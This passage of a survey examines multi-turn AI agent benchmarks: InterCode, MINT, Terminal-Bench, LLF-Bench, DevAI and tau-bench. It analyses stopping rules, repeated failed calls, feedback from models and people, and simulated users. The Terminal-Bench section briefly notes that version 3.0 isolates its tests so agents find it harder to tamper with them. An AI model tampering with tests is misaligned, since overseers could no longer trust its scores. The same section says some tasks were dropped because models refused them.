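Lemur-Chat beat the other two open models on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, Bash, CodeLlama led by 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200. Bash was the only one of Lemur's 13 agent benchmarks on which another open model beat it. CodeLlama's scores on the two Python datasets are a poor measure of debugging because they reflect the wrongly marked code that Wang and colleagues had already noticed in MINT.

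A final success rate combines the ability to write good code on the first try with the ability to improve it. For SQL, Xu and colleagues also plotted success after each turn. Lemur-Chat started a little below GPT-3.5 and finished one point above it, or about ten questions. Google's text-bison-001 started at the same level as Lemur-Chat but barely improved.

CodeLlama solved almost nothing on the first turn but recovered on the second. The instructions suggested `SHOW TABLES` as a way to learn about the database, and CodeLlama ran it first even though it already had the schema. The steep rise in its curve between the first two turns comes from that wasted turn and is not evidence of learning from an error.

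The gap between Lemur-Chat and GPT-4 widened with difficulty, from 2.4 points on easy questions to 22.9 on the hardest. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 was better at interaction over many turns. That may be right, but harder queries are also harder to write correctly on the first try, and the breakdown by difficulty doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Who decides when the agent is finished

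InterCode's Try Again condition has a flaw that affects all of these ten-turn scores. The harness runs the grader after every action and ends the episode as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the agent never has to judge whether its answer is right. The agent also sees its reward on each turn, which shows how close its answer is to correct.

An agent in real use gets no such help. It may replace a correct figure that it doubts, and it will stop too early if it believes a wrong one. Try Again prevents both mistakes. It also counts every command as a proposed answer, so the agent has up to ten guesses, whereas MINT allows two. The score therefore partly measures whether at least one of several tries succeeds, as pass@k does. Lemur's scores for GPT-3.5 match InterCode's Try Again scores on both SQL and Bash, so they presumably have the same problem.

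Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with two methods that let the agent decide when to stop. ReAct prompts the model to alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions. Plan & Solve prompts it to write a plan and then carry out the steps.

| GPT-3.5 | Who ends the episode | SQL success | SQL commands with errors | Bash success | Bash commands with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Again | Grader | 47.3% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
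| ReAct | Agent | 58.7% | 6.9% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| Plan & Solve | Agent | 49.1% | 16.2% | 28.0% | 53.3% |

On Bash, the success rate fell from 46.5% under Try Again to 20.5% under ReAct. The drop can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone, because the ReAct prompt also added worked examples and left out the reward shown in the Try Again prompt. On SQL, ReAct did better despite the harder stopping rule. In one of its examples, a query fails and the agent lists the tables and then reads the columns, which is what the SQL tasks require. That probably explains why the share of commands with errors dropped from 46.4% to 6.9%.

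One task shows the difference between Try Again and ReAct. GPT-3.5 had to name the series on the channel that broadcast an episode called "A Love of a Lifetime". Under Try Again, it first queried tables that didn't exist, then looked up the real ones, but kept inventing column names until it ran out of turns. Under ReAct, it listed the tables first and found that the episode was on channel 700. It then guessed a column name, got an error, checked the columns and corrected the query. It submitted the right answer on the seventh turn.

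Agents had less to discover on Bash, so the examples could help less, and the harm from having to decide when to stop without help should be easier to see. Most surprisingly, GPT-3.5 solved fewer Bash tasks with ten turns under ReAct than the 34.5% it solved in a single turn. The grader may be part of the reason, because it compares the agent's *latest* output with that of the reference command. An agent that moves a folder and then lists the directory to check its work leaves the listing as its latest output, and can lose a point it had already earned. Under Try Again, the episode would have ended before the check.

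The choice of method also affected which tasks GPT-3.5 solved. ReAct and Plan & Solve together solved 76 of the Bash tasks, but only 21 of those were solved by both. A Bash score from either method alone is therefore a poor measure of what the model could do.

The InterCode team tried 15 of the SQL tasks themselves, choosing when to submit, and solved 13. Most of their mistakes were syntax errors in complicated queries. They also worked differently from the models, which tended to attempt everything in one query. To find the average weight of the most popular dog breed, a person might first look up the breed and then use it in a second query.

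### Repeating a failed action

Success rates in InterCode levelled off well before the tenth turn. In later turns, models often repeated earlier commands or made small changes to a query that needed a new approach. Yang and colleagues suggest that models had more trouble identifying the relevant parts of the history as it grew.

Some apparent failures to learn may have been grading errors. In one Bash episode, the instruction was to "count md5sum" of all the Python files in a folder. An MD5 sum is a fingerprint for data, so it isn't obvious what counting one means. GPT-3.5 first counted the files and got 4. Its fourth command printed a fingerprint that matches the reference answer, apart from three leading characters that seem to have been lost when the paper was printed. The only other visible difference is a trailing hyphen, which `md5sum` adds and GPT-3.5 had removed. GPT-3.5 took six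 more turns and failed.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied repetition under much tighter control. Most harnesses add a failed call and its error message to the transcript, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the call. Gumaan measured whether it does. Let C be the transcript before the attempt, a the action that fails, o the error message, and π the probability that the model gives to an action. The "corrective gain" is

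G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

G is positive if seeing the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call, and negative if it made the model more likely to.

Gumaan tested six small models from four families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones in fixed ways, such as dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name, so every model faced the same mistakes. G was negative for all six models. On average, each token in the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable after the failure. When Gumaan limited the choice to four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan also tested three of the models on faulty Python programs with real interpreter output and found an effect of about the same size per token.

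A shift in probability matters only if it changes what the agent does. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they produced the exact failed call in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The three SmolLM2 models did so after the failure in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. The acknowledgement alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text already in the transcript, and the error message was too weak to stop them. Making the message more helpful, even by naming the argument to use, did not measurably change how likely the models were to repeat the call.

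Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks, with up to six actions each, and varied how the harness handled failures.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also instructs the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
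| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt caused by far the most repeated mistakes. It put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks the most probable token will then make it again. Some randomness in choosing tokens would make this repetition less likely.

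Reducing repeated calls did not lead to more solved tasks. In one episode, the model tried to save the result of a conversion with `content=str(54.6806)`, which the harness couldn't parse, and repeated the call until it ran out of steps. When the harness blocked the repeat, the model kept the faulty argument and added pieces of the error message to the call. Instructing the model not to repeat calls gave the highest success rate, but it solved only four more tasks out of 24 than with the standard harness, and the amount of repetition hardly changed.

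These results may not apply to the leading models of 2026, which are far larger than any that Gumaan tested. Within each family, the effect was milder in the larger model. The study is better evidence about small models that run on a laptop, and about harnesses, where the way a failure is recorded can matter more than how well the error message is worded.

### Terminal-Bench

InterCode's Bash tasks usually require one command or a short chain of them. Later terminal tests involve whole jobs, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a server, in which an agent may encounter dozens of errors. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench as the standard benchmark of this kind.

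Terminal-Bench launched with 80 handmade tasks, and version 2.0 had 89. Each task has an instruction, a Docker container, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task can be solved. The benchmark includes a simple agent, Terminus 2, so that researchers can compare models in the same harness. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus 2 as a ReAct-style agent that sends keystrokes to a terminal session kept open throughout the task.

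According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the new version fixed 28 faulty tasks out of the 89 in version 2.0. Some depended on outside software that had changed, some gave a valid solution too little time or computing power, and some had tests that didn't match the instructions. No task remained unsolved after the repairs.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 was becoming too easy by mid-2026. On its leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1%, each in its own company's harness. When both ran in the Terminus 2 harness, Claude Fable 5 led with 80.4% to GPT-5.5's 78.2%, although the margins of error are about two points either way. GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% in September.

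*TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that a high score on such tests may not show that an agent can handle routine jobs, because the tasks often differ from developers' everyday work.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones in seven domains. Some are well outside ordinary programming, such as producing a formal proof, a musical score or a computer-aided design file. Agents can use the internet but are instructed not to search for solutions to the task, and the harness shows them how much time they have.

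Version 3.0 also runs the tests in a separate container, to which the harness copies the agent's files when the attempt ends. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests. It also means that, unlike in InterCode's Try Again condition, the agent has to decide from compiler errors, logs and its own checks whether the work is done.

The best launch scores on version 3.0 were 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. The new tasks widened Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than Fable 5 but used about half as many tokens.

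The newest version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is mainly a maintenance update. The team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66 according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Two of the eight had become too easy, meaning every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Two had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach, so an agent that ran out of time while working through errors on version 3.0 might succeed on 4.0. Under the team's numbering system, a change in the first digit means everyone has to rerun the models, so the 34.4% from version 3.0 doesn't carry over. The launch results for 3.0 also leave out GPT-6 Astra. The team reports that models still have plenty of room to improve on 4.0 in both cost and performance.

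## Using human comments on an attempt

A compiler can show that a program doesn't run, but an agent usually needs someone to look at its work to find out that the program solves the wrong problem. In agent benchmarks, human feedback means comments on something the agent has already done, given while it can still act on them. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), the term refers to judgements that developers use to train a model beforehand. Because people are slow and expensive, benchmarks often use a language model in place of the person.

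### Verdicts, explanations and suggestions

A comment can give a verdict on the attempt, explain what was good or bad about it, or suggest what to do next. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) is a set of tasks in which the experimenter can switch each kind of comment on or off. It takes these three kinds from education research and splits explanations and suggestions into positive and negative ones. The examples below are invented to fit one of these tasks, in which the agent moves through connected rooms in search of treasure.

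| Kind of comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | You haven't reached the treasure yet. |
| Explanation of a good action | Going north helped, because it brought you closer. |
| Explanation of a bad action | Going west was a mistake, because it led you away. |
| Suggestion of what to do | Take the east door next. |
| Suggestion of what to avoid | Don't take the south door next. |

LLF-Bench has eight sets of problems, which include writing a haiku with the right number of syllables, recommending films and moving objects with a robot arm. Some sets support only certain kinds of comments. The parking task, for example, has verdicts and explanations but no suggestions. The environment also computes a numerical reward, but the agent isn't supposed to see it and has to learn from the comments.

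A program writes the comments from templates, with about 4 to 20 paraphrases of each, so that developers can't tune an agent to one wording. Comments made this way are cheap and repeatable. In the simulated house, the program works from an optimal sequence of actions, so it knows what the agent should do next, which a human commenter often wouldn't.

### MINT with and without comments

MINT's comments come from GPT-4 instead. Wang and colleagues gave each model up to five turns per task, once without comments and once with a comment from GPT-4 after every turn. They measured the difference between the two success rates:

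Δ_feedback = SR_5 with comments − SR_5 without comments

GPT-4 had instructions to act like a teacher and guide the agent without giving away the solution. The table shows results from 2023 for seven of the models. The last column is the gain divided by the percentage of tasks the model failed without comments.

| Model | Without comments | With comments | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
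|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.2 | 51.4 | 15.2 | 24% |
| CodeLlama-34B (base) | 28.2 | 42.7 | 14.5 | 20% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 8.7 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 19% |
| Claude 2 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 10.1 | 17% |
| Claude Instant | 45.9 | 52.4 | 6.5 | 12% |
| Lemur-Chat | 37.0 | 43.7 | 6.7 | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 69.5 | 68.8 | −0.7 | −2% |

The last column divides each model's gain by its failure rate without comments, because a strong model has less room to improve. GPT-3.5 failed 63.8% of the tasks without comments, and comments raised its score by 15.2 points, so its share is 15.2/63.8, or 24%. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct gained the most points of any model that Wang and colleagues tested, but its share is smaller than GPT-3.5's because its starting score was so low. These are net figures, since a comment can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded.

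GPT-4 didn't benefit from its own comments. It solved about four fewer tasks out of 586, which is close to no change at all.

### What the commenter knew

A comment that contains the answer would raise the success rate without showing much about the agent's ability to use criticism. By default, GPT-4 didn't see the reference solution in these runs. But it could solve 69.5% of the tasks by itself, so it could often have revealed the answer in its comments.

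The episode about the roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0 shows how this can happen. When GPT-3.5 first calculated −5, GPT-4's feedback was positive and recommended submitting it. After the harness rejected −5, GPT-4 wrote out the correct calculation, (−1)³ × (−5)/1, so GPT-3.5 only had to do the arithmetic. GPT-4's explanation of the error was also wrong. It attributed the error to GPT-3.5's formula, which is equivalent to GPT-4's for a cubic, but the mistake was the sign of the constant. GPT-3.5 still succeeded because GPT-4's suggestion contained nearly the whole answer.

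Something similar may have happened on ALFWorld, the simulated house. Comments raised the base version of CodeLlama-34B from 63.4% to 84.3%, the same score GPT-4 got without comments. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that CodeLlama was good at using feedback, but one would also expect this result if GPT-4 was more or less choosing the actions.

They then varied what GPT-4 knew and how much it could write, with GPT-3.5 as the agent. The figures are percentage-point gains over GPT-3.5's results without comments.

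| Comments from GPT-4 | Reasoning | ALFWorld | Coding | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, every turn, no reference solution | 13.4 | 24.6 | 9.6 | 15.1 |
| Written, every turn, with reference solution | 16.9 | −9.0 | 18.4 | 11.4 |
| "Good" or "bad" only, every turn | 2.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Written, only after a proposed solution | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Telling the agent only whether its attempt was correct produced less than a fifth of the gain from written comments, so most of the benefit came from explanations and suggestions. On coding, the gain almost doubled when commenters could see the reference solution. Their comments may have leaked answers or diagnosed errors better, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

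On ALFWorld, giving GPT-4 the reference solution made its comments harmful. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became confused when the agent's actions differed from the reference ones. That seems plausible, because a household task usually has many solutions. For example, one reference solution for putting two pepper shakers in a drawer involves searching shelves, drawers and countertops in a particular order, but an agent could easily find the shakers another way.

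### Changing the commenter

Wang and colleagues also kept GPT-3.5 as the agent and changed the model that commented on its work.

| Commenter | Commenter's own success rate | Change in GPT-3.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5 | +15.2 |
| Claude Instant | 45.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (16k version) | 40.3 | −10.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B (base) | 28.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama-2-70B (base) | 26.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 17.9 | −14.0 |
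| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 17.1 | +3.2 |

The same agent gained 15 points or lost 14 depending on which model commented. Δ_feedback therefore depends on both the agent and the commenter, and two agents' gains are comparable only if they had the same commenter.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to solve tasks could be unrelated to its ability to give useful comments. Comments from CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, the weakest solver, helped GPT-3.5, but GPT-4, the best solver, was also by far the best commenter. The correlation between solving and commenting scores is 0.61 across all seven models and 0.07 without GPT-4. Seven models are too few to show whether the two abilities are related.

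Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for a person. They divided 113 partly finished attempts at random between two people, so that each attempt got one human comment. A comment took 96 seconds on average. Two other people then compared these comments with GPT-4's. They judged GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human comment more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equally helpful in the rest.

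GPT-3.5 then continued each attempt with one comment or the other. It succeeded in 32.7% of the 113 attempts with a human comment (37 successes) and 33.6% with GPT-4's (38 successes). The result is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of several points. Wang and colleagues also give no success rate for the same attempts without a comment, so we can't tell how much either kind helped. The human comments came from annotators reading someone else's transcript, and a user who had set the task for a reason might have noticed different things.

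Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 in the same way for Lemur's human-feedback test, on MINT's 452 reasoning and coding problems.

| Model | Without comments | With comments | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.8 | 22.1 | 5.3 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 11.1 | 15.3 | 4.2 |
| Lemur-70B-Chat | 30.3 | 38.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 | 46.9 | 12.4 |

They also list GPT-4 without comments as an upper bound. Its average of 69.1% must be an error, because it is higher than GPT-4's score on either part of the test.

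Lemur-Chat gained more than the other open models, mainly on coding, where its success rate rose from 27.2% to 44.9%. On reasoning, the Lemur and MINT papers both report that it solved 31.6% of the problems without comments. With comments, MINT reports 32.6% and Lemur 35.8%, a difference of ten problems that neither paper explains. GPT-4 may have written different comments on another run. Cheng and colleagues objected to this sort of variability in MINT. They preferred templates for that reason, and because a model's comments cost money and may not reflect the variety of ways people give feedback.

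MINT found that models that had gone through instruction tuning or RLHF usually gained less from comments than the base models they came from, a result that attracted attention in 2023. For CodeLlama-13B, for example, the gain fell from 13.5 points to 7.8. But CodeLlama-7B gained more after tuning, and so did Vicuna-7B compared with the Llama 2 model it was built on. Wang and colleagues also list Lemur-Chat as an exception, which is true of its total score with comments but not of its gain (6.7 points, against 7.5 for the base model). They thought it was hard to conclude that RLHF hurts performance in general, and the finding is a poor guide to models whose developers now train them for long interactions.

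### Newer models and better-informed commenters

The comments in MINT could be wrong, so an agent might fail because of a misleading one. Several later experiments reduce this problem by giving the commenter the right answer.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant one error in each. The model might swap a cause with its effect, or drop the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote comments at three levels of detail. Another model then revised the answer, with or without a comment, and a stronger model judged whether the revision fixed the error.

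| Comment | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detailed comments helped both models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that the smaller one, Qwen, benefited far more, gaining 31.6 points against Gemini's 9.3. However, Gemini had less room to improve because it found most of the errors without help. The gains from the most detailed comments amounted to 68% of the errors Gemini left unfixed without a comment and 62% of those Qwen left, so Gemini used corrections at least as well when it needed them.

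These models had one chance to revise, whereas *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds of comments on their answers to problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments and had access to the correct answer, a worked solution where there was one, and all the previous attempts. A filter removed the final answer from the comments but left the intermediate steps. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models.

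Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Detailed comments helped much more than verdicts alone. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with detailed comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below the score that Jiang and colleagues estimated they would reach if they used every comment fully. On AIME, even the best stayed 15 to 25 points short.

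The results on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, are especially odd. An agent that ruled out each rejected option would get every question right by its fourth try, but Maverick got only about 86% right with ten rounds of verdicts. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often went back to the same one or two options even after being told they were wrong. Gumaan's small models similarly repeated failed tool calls.

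Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to sort the two Claude versions' remaining failures by cause. Human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96% of them. Depending on the dataset and the version, 62.8% to 100% of the failures were labeled "feedback resistance", meaning that the comment was good but the model failed to use it. The highest percentages are based on few cases, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

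"Resistance" may also be the wrong word for some of these failures. No model got above 20% on a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, whereas both versions of Claude became almost perfect at normal five-digit multiplication. The poor results on the hexadecimal task seem to reflect difficulty with the arithmetic at least as much as with the comments.

Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes. Neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor the popularity of the subject predicted how much the model improved. To force variety, they had the model generate 25 answers, and the harness discarded any the model had already tried. This raised scores, but not to the target.

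### Guided programming on DevAI

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, comments could never lower a score, because the harness kept each correct answer and asked for another try only on the wrong ones. Revising a program is riskier, because fixing one part can break another.

Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, tested this on DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks in machine learning and data science. Each task has a list of requirements, some of which depend on others. In one, the agent must load a collection of tweets, clean the text, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. For a task with m requirements, the score is

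S = (1/m) Σ_j g(r_j) · I[all prerequisites of r_j are met]

Here g(r_j) is 1 if the program meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A classifier therefore gets no credit if the agent never loaded the tweets.

An "interviewer" model compared each program with a reference solution, looked at any errors from running it, and gave hints. The agent then revised the program, and this repeated until the interviewer accepted it or the rounds ran out. The table shows the average percentage of requirements met, with GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer.

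| Agent | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

Hints moved o4-mini from third place to first but made two of the five agents perform worse. GPT-3.5 had trouble retaining earlier corrections and often failed to write out the whole program again when revising it. Only the final version is scored, so an incomplete revision lowers the score even if an earlier version was better. GPT-4.1-mini lost more than nine points with hints, even though the interviewer was another copy of GPT-4.1-mini that had access to the solution.

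Poor hints don't seem to explain the losses, since experts rated 100 of the hints at an average of 4.32 out of 5. But when the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave the hints, most agents improved only slightly.

The interviewer sometimes nearly gave away the solution. One hint gave o3-mini the function to call, the exact name of the dataset and the configuration to use. All the models improved most on requirements about datasets and the computing environment, where they may only have lacked a name or a location. Some of the gain on DevAI therefore comes from receiving a missing fact, which takes no skill at revising a program. The scores are also noisy, since the grading model marked the reference solutions as meeting only 92.6% of the requirements.

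### Comments from real users and reviewers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used comments from real conversations with chatbots. They had a model find messages in which a user objected to an answer or asked for a clarification, and removed those that reflected personal preference, such as a complaint that a requested pasta recipe should be vegan. They then had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revise 1,000 of the original answers, with and without the user's comment.

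With the comment, Gemini resolved the issue in 89% of cases, up from 70% without it, and Qwen in 53%, up from 26%. These figures are much less reliable than those for planted errors. Agreement between the judge and a human annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 here. The judge also assessed whether the revision addressed the user's comment, which is easier for a model that has read the comment. Nobody could ask the original users whether they were satisfied.

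The choice of grader made a large difference. When the judge only had to pick the better of two revisions, it often preferred the one written without a comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when only the revision with the comment had resolved the issue, the judge chose correctly between Gemini's revisions in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% with real comments. A judge model seems to have trouble noticing errors that a similar model can't find by itself. MINT avoids this problem in its maths and coding tasks by checking the answer directly.

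Code review provides a larger record of people commenting on agents' work. When a programmer or an agent proposes a change to a shared project, called a pull request, reviewers can ask for revisions before accepting it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) classifies their comments. Human reviewers were trying to understand the code in 31% of their comments on code by people and 17% of their comments on code by agents. In another 4–6%, they shared knowledge of the project, such as by pointing to an existing file that showed how to set up a release. None of LLF-Bench's five kinds of comment obviously covers questions, although Cheng and colleagues planned to add one that would.

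*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. There may have been more rounds because agents are worse at using corrections, because their initial code needed more of them, or both. Many agent-written pull requests receive no review, so the ones with comments may not be typical.

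## Users who hold missing information or act themselves

In MINT, GPT-4 commented on work the agent had already done, as a customer does when objecting that a customer-service agent refunded the wrong order. Sometimes, though, the agent can't do the work without the customer. If a customer writes "I'd like to return a water bottle", the agent has to ask which order it came in and where the refund should go. When a customer's phone has no signal, the customer may need to take out the SIM card and put it back because the agent can't reach the phone, so the agent has to explain the step and find out whether it worked.

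Benchmarks can leave out facts to test whether an agent notices what it doesn't know, and include steps that only the customer can carry out to test whether it can direct somebody else.

### Tau-bench and the hidden instruction

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer. For each task, the agent gets a policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Only the simulated user gets the instruction, which describes who the customer is and what they want. The simulated user can't see the agent's tool calls, so each side has information the other doesn't. The retail domain has 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, and the airline domain has 50 tasks, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools.

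In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The agent must identify her, find the order, apply the rule and work out that the return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. To pass, it must make the return, make no other change to the database, and include both amounts in its messages.

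The instruction is this detailed because the grader accepts only one final database. If an instruction left out a preference that affected the outcome, such as how the customer wanted to pay, the simulated user might answer differently on each run. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, examined those it rarely or never completed, and rewrote unclear instructions. Real customers often make up their minds during the conversation, whereas a tau-bench customer almost always has a preference already, though they may be slow to reveal it.

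GPT-4o had the best scores in 2024, 61% on retail and 35% on airline, but it was much less likely to solve the same task on every one of several tries. Removing the policy lowered its retail score by only 4.4 points, so common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it could solve. On airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership and cabin class, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

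Yao and colleagues also read 40 failed retail episodes. Four failed because of a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction. In another, the customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items", and the agent immediately exchanged one, which used up the only exchange the policy allowed. The simulated user had approved it without knowing the rule, as a real customer probably would have, so the agent needed to ask for the complete list first.

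### Tau2-bench and the customer's phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. The agent has 13 tools, mainly for the phone company's records. The user has 30 tools for a simulated phone. Half of them read the phone's status, and the other half change something.

In one episode, a simulated user named John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The agent looks up his account and asks whether airplane mode is on. He calls a tool that reads the phone's network status and confirms that airplane mode is on. He turns it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognise, and reinsert it, and the signal comes back. The agent makes one tool call in the episode and the user makes four.

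Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralised POMDP, a version of the POMDP with more than one player, each of whom sees only part of the state. Their tuple is

(S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M), where i is either the agent or the user

Each player has its own actions A_i and observations O_i, and M is the set of messages they can send each other. The state S combines the company's database, the phone and the conversation history. Only one player acts at a time, by calling a tool or sending a message. Only the player who calls a tool sees its result, while a message becomes the other player's observation. The transition function, T: S × A → S × O, therefore returns both the new state and a player's observation of it. R gives a reward for the state, and U contains the user's scenario and the agent's policy.

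In John Smith's case, airplane mode was part of the state from the beginning. The agent could learn about it only if Smith checked the right thing and described it correctly.

A program builds the telecom tasks out of small faults. Each fault comes with three sets of functions:

| Functions | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Create the fault | Turn airplane mode on |
| Solution | Repair it, using tools the agent or user has | Toggle airplane mode |
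| Check | Test the final state | Confirm that the phone has service |

Faults that exclude each other, or are alternatives, belong to the same group. The program makes a task by taking at most one fault from each of 15 groups and joining their functions. It then confirms that the problem remains until the last solution function has run, and that the checks pass afterward. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with a balance of problems and difficulty.

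Some tasks also give the customer a personality. One customer is a patient 41-year-old office administrator. The more difficult one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos. Agents did worse with the librarian than with the administrator. When the customer had no described personality, they did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse.

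In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the telecom tasks that needed more than seven actions.

### Guiding a customer compared with acting alone

Barres and colleagues removed the user to find out how much of the difficulty came from communication. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool, including those for the phone. In John Smith's case, it could turn off airplane mode and reseat the SIM card itself.

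Compared with this condition, having to guide a user lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25, so the two models must have solved about 52% and 67% of the tasks when acting alone. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a more critical bottleneck than reasoning. That's hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's results, since it still failed about 48% of the tasks with full control of the phone. Removing the user reduced its failure rate by 27%, from 66%, and o4-mini's by 43%.

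Even these shares may be a little high. The written summary included the conditions for success, which an agent talking to a customer has to work out. Removing the simulated user also removed its mistakes.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a leaderboard covering 30 models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. With 114 tasks, a score of 99.3% means that a model fails fewer than one task per run on average, so the telecom domain can no longer distinguish between the best models.

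Small models can also improve a lot. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated user. They rewarded the final result and also used each user reply to rate what the agent had just done. A reply scored +1 if it confirmed something or supplied a requested detail, 0 if it was vague, and −1 if it challenged the agent or asked for clarification. The model's telecom score rose from 2.6% before training to 83.6%, although the reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks. Rewarding only the final result raised it to 26.3%.

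However, language models played the customers in both training and testing, so an agent could get very good at dealing with simulated users without getting as good with people.

### Mistakes by simulated users

A simulated user can fail to follow its instruction. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

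| Domain | Conversations | User errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |

According to the paper's caption for these results, telecom had no critical errors. This must be a mistake, because the table and the main text both give a rate of 6%.

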